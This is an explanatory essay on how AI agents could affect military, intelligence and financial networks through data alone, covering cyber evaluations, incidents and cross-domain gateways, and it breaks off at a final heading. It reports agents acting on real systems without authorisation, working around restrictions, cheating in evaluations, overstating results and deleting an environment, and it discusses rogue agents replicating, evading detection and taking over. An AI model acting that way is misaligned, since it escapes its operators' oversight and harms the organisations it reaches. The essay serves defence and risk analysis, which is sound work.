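# How an AI acting only through computers could affect military, intelligence and financial networks, and what protects them

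## Military, intelligence and financial networks, and what digital access to them can change

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and banks do most of their work through computer networks. Orders, satellite images, payment instructions and share prices all travel as data, and people and machines act on that data. An AI system with no body can therefore affect the physical world if it can get into those networks and change the data, or mislead the people who use them. The most relevant systems are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using software tools such as a web browser or an email account. Human hackers attacked all these kinds of networks long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence about the networks' weak points comes from those attacks.

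### The networks

Military networks separate information by how secret it is. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs communications for the Pentagon, described two of the main American networks in a 2009 fact sheet, *Network Services (NS)*, now archived. NIPRNet carries unclassified data for combat support and gives its users access to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information up to the level of Secret. According to the fact sheet, it is the Defense Department's largest command-and-control data network, used for joint planning and for the software commanders use to direct forces. The fact sheet is old, but the networks are still divided this way. A third network, the Defense Intelligence Agency's JWICS, carries Top Secret information. It began in the 1990s as a video link between the agency's headquarters and the Pentagon and now has hundreds of thousands of users,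 according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. So even a network with no open connection to the internet can have a very large number of users, any of whom an outsider might try to deceive. The unclassified network matters militarily too, because combat support includes supply and transport, and an army must be able to trust its fuel deliveries.

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Policymakers, including the president, decide which questions need answers, according to the US intelligence community's guide, *How the IC Works*. Officers then collect material from secret and open sources, such as foreign newspapers. Processing puts this material into a form that analysts can use. The analysts add context and judgement, and the result, called finished intelligence, goes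 to political and military leaders, whose further questions start the cycle again. ASIS International's *The Six Steps in the Intelligence Cycle* adds evaluation, an ongoing check of the product for accuracy, bias, relevance and timeliness. In practice, impatient policymakers sometimes take reports straight from collection, before analysts have had a chance to catch a false one.

A bank that orders a payment sends another bank an instruction, often across borders through Swift, a cooperative that carries such messages, but the instruction itself moves no money. The next step is clearing, which the Bank for International Settlements' *CPMI Glossary* defines as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before settlement. Clearing may include netting, so that if one bank owes another 100 and the other owes it 90, only 10 has to move. Settlement is the final transfer of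 money or securities that discharges the obligation. Stock exchanges also pass their trades on for clearing and settlement. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' *Financial Market Infrastructure* defines the term to include payment systems, securities depositories and central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *About Financial Market Infrastructure* adds that these bodies help to coordinate what happens when a member defaults. A central securities depository, whose records are in practice what most investors own, must also make sure that nobody creates, destroys or alters securities by accident or fraud.

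### From a change in data to a change in the world

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider could enter or influence it. A bank's attack surface includes its servers, its software suppliers and the clerk who answers the telephone. An intelligence agency's includes every foreign website its analysts read, because a story planted there could influence the agency without any break-in.

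An intruder can steal data, alter it or block access to it. Theft by itself leaves the system running and changes nothing physical, but stolen passwords and knowledge of office routines make a later forgery far more convincing. Staff notice blocked access quickly and can switch to telephones or paper if they have kept them. Alteration, which security specialists call an integrity attack, is often the hardest to handle because everything still appears to work, so people keep making decisions based on wrong data.

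A cyber-physical effect is a change in the physical world caused by a change in data or software. The most direct way to produce one is to command a machine. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, worked this way. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that its makers are not known to have used AI. Commanding a machine works only if the machine accepts orders from software and no mechanical stop, lock or hand-operated valve blocks the action.

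An AI that shows people false information doesn't need to control any machine, because the people carry out the physical action themselves. For example, a radar display showing an aircraft that does not exist could lead a crew to fire. This works only if the crew believes the display and no other source they can check contradicts it.

Forging an instruction exploits a different mistake, which is about who sent it. The recipient may otherwise understand the situation perfectly, like a clerk who correctly completes a payment that the director never ordered. An out-of-band check, which confirms the message through a separate channel, would help that clerk more than better information about the world. So would a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together.

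Withholding a service is the crudest of the four routes. If the dispatch software at a fuel depot stops, the lorries stay where they are even though nobody has tampered with them. The harm depends mostly on how long the outage lasts and whether anyone remembers how to work without the software. An attacker can also combine routes, for example by disabling the telephones to make a forged order harder to check.

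### Who or what is behind the act

The same forged payment could come from people directing an AI, from an AI pursuing its assigned task by means nobody approved, or from an AI pursuing its own aims. Public debate often confuses these problems. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers some help by asking of each risk whether anyone intended the harm, whether a human or an AI acted, and whether the AI succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they wanted.

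In the familiar form of misuse, people direct an AI. Chin and Chiodo's group cite an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, in which an allegedly state-sponsored group manipulated the coding agent Claude Code into carrying out a large share of the operation. Their example of an AI using unapproved means is a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, an AI agent working on the systems of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment behind a tool called Cost Explorer, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. There was no attack, and according to Chin and colleagues, the agent had inadvertently been given the authority to do what it did.

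An AI with aims of its own would seek something its operators never asked for, such as resources or its own continued operation, and keep seeking it when they object. Writers on AI takeover worry most about this cause, and it is the hardest to establish from an incident report, because an agent that works around a restriction to finish a chore may leave the same logs as one that does so for a purpose of its own. To tell them apart, investigators would have to see how the agent behaves after correction and across many tasks. This cause also does not fit easily into the usual division of AI risks into accident and misuse, which Chin adopts, because no person intends the harm and nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

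The bank that receives the forged payment can start with the same check whether a person or an AI wrote it, since a call to the real director exposes the forgery. How to prevent the next one depends on the cause. Chin pairs deliberate misuse with measures such as checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious users, and unintended harm with accountability and failure analysis. Both sets of measures do little about an AI that conceals its goals. Limits on what the system can reach and a reliable way to stop it are more useful in that case.

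### Which part of control each route attacks

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a government controls its food supply if it can decide that shops should have bread and then make that happen. It may lose that ability without any AI having gained it. Most writing about "loss of control" uses the term to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI, which Chin and colleagues think leaves out why people wanted control.

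They argue that a system needs a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention to achieve goals in a changing environment. After it acts, it senses again, partly to see what its own action has done. The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback in machines and living things, and a thermostat is the standard simple example. In a military headquarters, radar and reports provide the sensing, a commander and staff make the decisions, and orders to units are the intervention. The four routes attack the loop at different points.

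| Route | Part of the loop under attack | Military example | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing people false information | Observing | A radar track with no aircraft behind it | A false account balance |
| Forging an instruction | Deciding | A fake order to move a unit | A fake order to pay a supplier |
| Commanding a machine | Intervening | A drone that follows an intruder's course | A cash machine that pays out on an intruder's signal |
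| Withholding a service | Any of the three | A dead radio link | A failed card network |

Some cases fit more than one category in the table. A forged order usurps the decision of the commander whose name it bears, but it also causes a failure of observing in the unit that receives it, because the unit mistakes who sent it. Chin and colleagues would accept both descriptions, because they hold that one must always ask who has lost control and at what level. False information can also reach the deciding step when it comes from a decision support system, which is software that summarises information or recommends actions to a person who decides. An outage may stop a headquarters from receiving information, keep its leaders from conferring, or prevent them from sending out a sound decision.

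An organisation can also fail when every part of the loop is working. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby held that a system must have enough capacity to counter the disturbances its environment produces, a principle known as the law of requisite variety. Chin and colleagues give the example of a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once. Too many messages can overwhelm a bank's fraud desk or an analyst in the same way. An AI that can produce many plausible messages with little effort does not need any one of them to be especially good if the people checking them have limited time.

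A loss of control at one level may stay there. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank because the iceberg opened five. Spare capacity of this kind keeps trouble at one bank from becoming a general failure of payments. But losses can also grow because of how people respond to them. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a government's AI border-monitoring system becomes unreliable, the government sends battle-ready troops to cover the gap, and the neighbouring state sees preparations for an attack. The original fault is modest and repairable, but the case shows how an attacker with no control over any weapon might still contribute to a war.

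### Whether digital access could be enough

Some writers go further and argue that a sufficiently capable AI could take power from humanity altogether, starting with only a network connection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of this argument in 2014. As Dubber and Lazar (2025) summarise it in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, an AI far beyond human intelligence could outsmart any containment, so people would have to solve the problem of control before building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, argues that an AI without a body could still get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as crime bosses have run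 their businesses from prison. It could also do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and take over robots as they become common. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* bases its argument on numbers. It argues that we would worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and that there is no reason to worry less about as many AIs.

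The comparison with prisoners shows that someone can have power without being physically free. It is weaker evidence of how far that power extends, because an imprisoned crime boss starts with a reputation, loyal associates and people outside who can punish disobedience. The supplement's recent examples are also modest. Users protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, and hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in AI-generated text. Drawing a crowd is much easier than getting two officers to break a procedure designed to stop them.

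Some sceptics argue that an AI confined to the internet would depend on people for its servers and electricity, and so would have reason not to turn on them. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post, describes this objection and rejects it. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a post on the blog Nintil, notes that takeover stories often rely on self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, and suggests that these may run into physical limits that the stories' writers have not examined enough. An autonomous weapon that escaped its operators would soon need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident. They add that designers can build physical controls and human overrides even into strategic weapons.

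Dubber and Lazar do not side with the sceptics, however, because they argue that software escapes the limits on weapons. A program can copy itself and attack without fuel or munitions, and they say a military cyber agent could do catastrophic damage to infrastructure well before anyone builds a superintelligence. They also complain that writers on AI takeover tend to show that disaster is conceivable without explaining how it would happen. Both points seem right, but a program still needs electricity, a connection and computers that can run it, and a large AI model needs much more computing hardware than an ordinary virus.

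The two camps disagree less than they seem to about whether an AI would depend on people. The Spectator's review of the 2025 book notes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a new superintelligence to need human help at first. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post that takes extinction seriously, also treats robots that can replace human labour as a necessary step. The camps still disagree about whether this dependence would give people any hold over the AI. It would if they knew what they were supporting and could stop. But engineers at a power station supply every customer on the grid without asking what each one does with the current, and a contractor paid by a shell company may never learn who the client was.

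The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To cause that, Axios says, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting being shut down. The outage at AWS required none of these except access, which the agent already had.

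## What AI agents can do inside computer networks

An outside attacker, unlike Kiro, has to gain access and then extend it, and security specialists usually divide that work into stages. Dubber and Lazar's paper on military cyber agents uses the best-known scheme, the seven-stage Cyber Kill Chain developed by the arms company Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information about the target, prepares a tool that fits a weakness there, and delivers it, perhaps by email. The tool then exploits the weakness so that the attacker can run commands on the machine. Next, the attacker installs something that keeps the way in open, and sets up a hidden channel for further instructions. In the last stage, "actions on objective", the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying files, altering a database or wiping a server.

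In practice an attacker repeats parts of this sequence several times. An employee's laptop can rarely be used to release a large payment or change a supply order, so the attacker has to move to other machines, collecting passwords and permissions along the way.

*A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), explains why hacking suits AI agents. Almost every step returns something software can read, such as an error message or a log entry, which the agent can use to choose its next step. An agent that tries a stolen password learns within seconds whether it works, while someone planning an advertising campaign may wait months for a result that clear. The bulletin adds that models improve fastest when feedback is this quick and clear, and that defenders can use the same skills to find and close weaknesses. But an agent gets no error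 message when a security team is quietly watching it, so it may be better at getting through a network than at avoiding detection.

### Tests on planted flaws and simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run some of the most detailed public tests of these skills. One set consists of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The testers plant a flaw in a system, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from end to end. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring AI agents'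 progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) describes the approach. Leading models get ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, completed 68.6% of such tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% a few weeks later, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had put Mythos Preview at 73%. The gap between the two figures for Mythos Preview is larger than the gap between the two models, so their ranking means little.

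Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the simulated company network completely, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received soon afterwards, took over the network in six of ten attempts, and that GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version, from April, had got stuck among the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part.

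AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks it had, and only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

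The results above are from the spring, and later models have done better. The security-testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a test on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process it found several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. One was in a widely used database system and would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it.

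Irregular also runs a benchmark of long attack scenarios, in which the agent has to plan and recover from its own failures. According to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7%. Astra averaged 59% and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. The best published score roughly doubled in five months. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

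### What an attempt costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 prices, this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper models such as DeepSeek. The researchers expect falling costs to make such attacks possible for less sophisticated groups.

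These prices are per attempt, and many attempts fail. If Mythos Preview used its whole budget every time and succeeded three times in ten, each takeover of the simulated network cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. Twenty hours of a human expert's time might well cost less. We can't tell from the prices of the cheapest models whether those models would ever finish. The strongest models in spring 2026 therefore probably helped attackers more by letting them run many agents at once than by saving them money. Anyone with the money can start a hundred agents in an afternoon but would struggle to hire a hundred experts.

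### How a test range differs from a defended network

In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. The ranges have no security staff and none of the usual defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

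Irregular's results suggest that evasion remains difficult for agents. On its short evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra had improved on nearly everything else. This is consistent with agents having become much better at the parts of an intrusion that give them feedback. Neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's top tier, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

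OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further, rating the company's own model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it has given a model that rating. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. The two assessments probably differ because "hardened" covers a wide range of targets. A hardened browser is a single product that an agent can study without time pressure, while a hardened network also has people who change things when they notice something odd.

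Test scores may also include runs in which the model took a shortcut the testers had not intended. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. It's hard to know which way to correct the scores, since a real attacker would take such shortcuts too.

This suggests that organisations whose networks resemble the ranges are the most exposed. A small haulage firm that supplies an army and communicates with it over an unclassified connection may well have no one watching its network at night. A classified command network is a much harder target, and an agent may not be able to reach it.

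### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker needs to find a weakness and turn it into a working attack. These are different skills, and in June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, looked at the evidence on Mythos Preview for each.

The evidence on exploiting flaws is strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some observers had thought the two models were equal because, according to Epoch, they were looking at either an earlier version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

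It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. At 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also set aside up to $100 million in credits for the work, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with older models. The developers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

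Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its predecessors had been good too. Epoch thinks the newer model's advantage is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. That still saves people a lot of time, because someone has to check every report. Irregular's later results on Astra weaken this sceptical reading somewhat, since Astra found and exploited zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on the same targets.

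### Attacks on real organisations

The fullest public account of AI agents in a real attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the intrusion work, from reconnaissance to gathering stolen data for removal. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the attackers broke into only a small number of these organisations. Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the human operators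 had to check its results.

The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the labour. People still chose the targets, and we cannot infer from this figure how the campaign would have gone without human involvement. The campaign does show that a state-backed group thought the tools good enough to use on real targets in 2025, when models were much weaker than they were a year later.

In 2026, agents also attacked real systems without being asked. AISI disclosed a case from its own testing in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety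 filters. Anthropic described four incidents in which the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it. At OpenAI, agents working on a hacking benchmark compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

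Most of these agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks by means nobody had approved, as Kiro did. Companies have tried to train models not to do this, with mixed results. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face case to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But later in September, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target gets from someone else) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model's good behaviour in one test therefore seems to be weak evidence that it will behave well in another.

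### The case that military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar argue that AI could cause a catastrophe before it becomes superintelligent. Their argument concerns fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They think such agents are nearly within reach, and that states will want them and use them to target electricity, fuel and water supplies. An agent that escaped control could then spread to so many machines that nobody could be sure of having removed it.

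They based their claim about feasibility on the stages of the kill chain. In 2025, they wrote that specialised AI tools could already handle every stage except the last. They called an agent's ability to decide for itself what to do once inside "the weakest link", because capture-the-flag contests are far tidier than real networks. They thought the remaining work was mostly joining the parts together.

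Later results have confirmed much of this. Single models can now complete long attacks in simulation without the separate modules for scraping, coding and phishing that Dubber and Lazar expected. They also imagine an agent ordered to disrupt an election. It reads the electoral commission's internal documents, learns that the commission prints the voter rolls a week before polling day, and wipes the servers the day before printing. AISI's ranges end at takeover, so they do not test this kind of judgement. I would not put much weight on this gap, because language models are good at drawing inferences from documents. The agent is likely to have more trouble with opponents who notice it and respond.

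Dubber and Lazar argue that software can interpret network traffic much more easily than a battlefield, because the traffic follows fixed formats. This is their answer to the objection that such an agent might be too brittle to work alone, especially against defenders who feed it misleading inputs. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, even though neither used AI or could adapt to the systems it encountered. Dubber and Lazar put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of what they count as a catastrophe, and the two programs came nowhere near that in lives lost. To cause that many deaths, an agent would probably have to keep power or water off across a wide area for a long time, which would be much harder where staff can run the plants by hand.

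Dubber and Lazar expect cyber agents to appeal most to smaller powers, as a cheap deterrent that could retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed the government. They also expect an arms race in which states field agents before testing them properly. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April to build cyber agents. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force has planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. It trains the agents in an isolated environment, and people check and retrain them before they work on the Army's network.

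Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, told DefenseScoop in August that people still made every decision about risk. In October he spoke of reducing the guardrails step by step as the agents learn. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after a wargame about a war in the Pacific, Army officials began to consider a policy that would allow agents more autonomy in wartime. The Army is therefore under pressure to give agents more autonomy, and officials expect that pressure to grow in a war. There is less evidence that it is rushing to do so or focusing on attack. Its published plans are mainly about defending its own networks, and it is training the agents in stages, though secret offensive programmes would not appear in the trade press.

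Replication is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could split its model into pieces, run them on machines in different countries and replace any that defenders removed. They acknowledge that slow connections between the pieces would hamper it, and they place the technology a few years away. Copying such large files might expose the agent, but they reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as the insurer Anthem without timely detection. Unlike stolen files, however, the agent's model would have to keep running after it was copied, on hardware that somebody owns and pays to power. Dubber and Lazar say it could hide best on idle or neglected hardware, so the difficulty of stopping it would depend largely on how much of that hardware exists.

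They doubt that a treaty would help, because a state cannot prove which cyber weapons it has without revealing the flaws they exploit, which others would then fix. They recommend instead that governments keep such tools from leaking, develop defences against AI intruders, divide critical networks into separate segments and maintain manual controls. Most of this advice is old and would be worth following against human attackers too.

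### Faster repairs and restricted release

Defenders use the same models. Firefox's developers fixed six times as many security bugs a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Epoch's readers that the new models did a year's worth of its usual penetration testing in under three weeks. Across the software industry, newly published critical flaws rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, although Aldasoro and colleagues warn that this count also reflects the growth of the industry.

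A fix protects only those who install it, and until they do, it can show attackers where the flaw is. Aldasoro and colleagues also think the costs favour the attacker, who needs only one way in, while the defender has to protect every system all the time. A bank that finds a flaw in shared software pays for the search while every other user benefits, so banks may search less than they should. Patching ordinary software also doesn't fix weaknesses in the cryptography it relies on, and AI models found some of these weaknesses in 2026.

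For these reasons developers have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting access to their most capable models. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to SC Media. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency had the model but that CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure, did not. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised users also gained access through a contractor within weeks of the model's announcement.

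Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the next model, which the company released in June. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block cybersecurity requests or pass them to a weaker model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

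None of these controls works on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI found in July 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. That same month, AISI and its American counterpart tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

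## Separated networks and the ways data still crosses

An agent cannot attack a network it cannot reach. The simplest way to put a network out of reach is an air gap, which means the network has no connection to any other. But a headquarters still needs satellite images, supply figures and software fixes, and most of these come from outside, so people carry them across on discs and memory sticks. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warns in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) that anyone who does this has in effect briefly bridged the gap.

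A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, so no software fault can make the receiving end send data back. A cross-domain solution is a gateway that inspects data passing between networks of different classification. It often combines diodes with filters, because a diode doesn't check the data that passes through it. Data entering the more secret network might carry malicious software, and data leaving it might contain secrets, so a good gateway has a separate path and separate checks for each direction.

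Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now discourages organisations from relying on a single device between two networks. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) aims to protect the whole route that data takes, and assumes that attackers can find or buy zero-days and combine several attacks. The NCSC's reasons include the use of AI to discover weaknesses, according to dig.watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC is also retiring its older designs for importing and exporting data.

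### One file through a gateway

Suppose a haulage contractor emails an army a document containing its delivery schedule, and a planner needs it on a secret network. The gateway, which blocks everything by default, receives the file on the less secret side and first checks that the sender, file type, size and arrival time match what it is set to accept. It also ends the sender's network connection and opens a new one on the other side, so that only the file's contents cross. These steps block files from unknown senders and attacks hidden in the network traffic itself. They do not stop an intruder who has taken over the contractor's real account, because the file then comes from an approved sender.

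Next, the gateway parses the file, separating it into text, pictures and any other files packed inside. A program disguised as a document usually fails at this point because its contents do not fit the format. But the parser is also software, and it regularly processes malicious files, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a foothold in the gateway. The Australian directorate therefore advises designers to layer the controls, so that no single failure lets an attack through, and to make the gateway stop passing data when a part of it breaks.

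The filters then compare the pieces with known malicious software. They may also open the file on a sealed test computer and record what it does. These methods work well against known attacks. A file that exploits a zero-day and stays inactive during the test may get past both.

The best defence against such a file is to rebuild it. The gateway discards the original and writes a new document with the same words and pictures, for example by converting each page to an image. This removes any hidden code, even if nobody knew it was there. The Australian guide recommends rebuilding over detection wherever possible, but some files cannot be rebuilt, such as software updates, which will not run unless they arrive exactly as their maker wrote them. Rebuilding also does not remove false information, because it is designed to preserve a document's meaning. If the schedule falsely lists forty lorries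 for Tuesday, the planner will receive the same false entry in the rebuilt copy.

Some gateways send files to a human reviewer before release, and a reviewer who knows the contractor's business might spot the false promise. According to the directorate, reviewers are poor at finding hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as files become longer and more frequent. An outsider might also deceive or recruit a reviewer.

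Finally, the gateway releases the document through a diode and records the transfer. Malicious software that gets through cannot send anything back by the same route. Most organisations also need a route down to a less classified network, where the gateway checks the document's classification label and searches for secrets. A spy has effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside harmless-looking data, and the directorate accepts that a gateway handling complex files can only reduce how much leaks through hidden channels.

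### Repeated attempts and the chance of being noticed

Every filter misses something, and an AI agent can produce many different files. Suppose a filter misses 1 hostile file in 1,000 and an attacker makes 1,000 independent tries. The chance that every try fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one file through.

If each failed try also has a 5% chance of being noticed and ending the attempt, the attacker gets another try only when the filter stops the file and nobody notices. The probability of that is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949. The chance of success is then 0.001 × (1 + 0.949 + 0.949² + …), with one term for each try, which adds up to about 2%. On average the attacker gets about 20 tries instead of 1,000.

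| Hostile files the filter misses | Chance that someone notices a failed try | Attacker's chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |

In this example, noticing one failure in a hundred helps about as much as making the filter ten times better. So an organisation that already has a good filter may gain more from paying someone to read the gateway's logs than from buying a better filter.

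The figures are invented, and the result depends on assumptions that may not hold. The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which is rarely true in practice. A filter that stops a file once will stop it every time, which helps the defender, but an attacker who has a copy of the gateway's software can practice on it as often as necessary without being noticed. The calculation also assumes that noticing an attempt ends the attack. That is wrong if the attacker can return through another account, or if the staff receive hundreds of false alarms a day and ignore the real one.

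A second filter with the same miss rate would cut the chance of success to about 0.1% even if nobody were watching, but only if the two filters had different weaknesses. Two products that use the same code to read images will miss the same malicious image. A diode also helps by cutting off the feedback that agents rely on, so an agent sending a file through one cannot tell whether the gateway blocked, lost or delivered it.

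### How separation has failed

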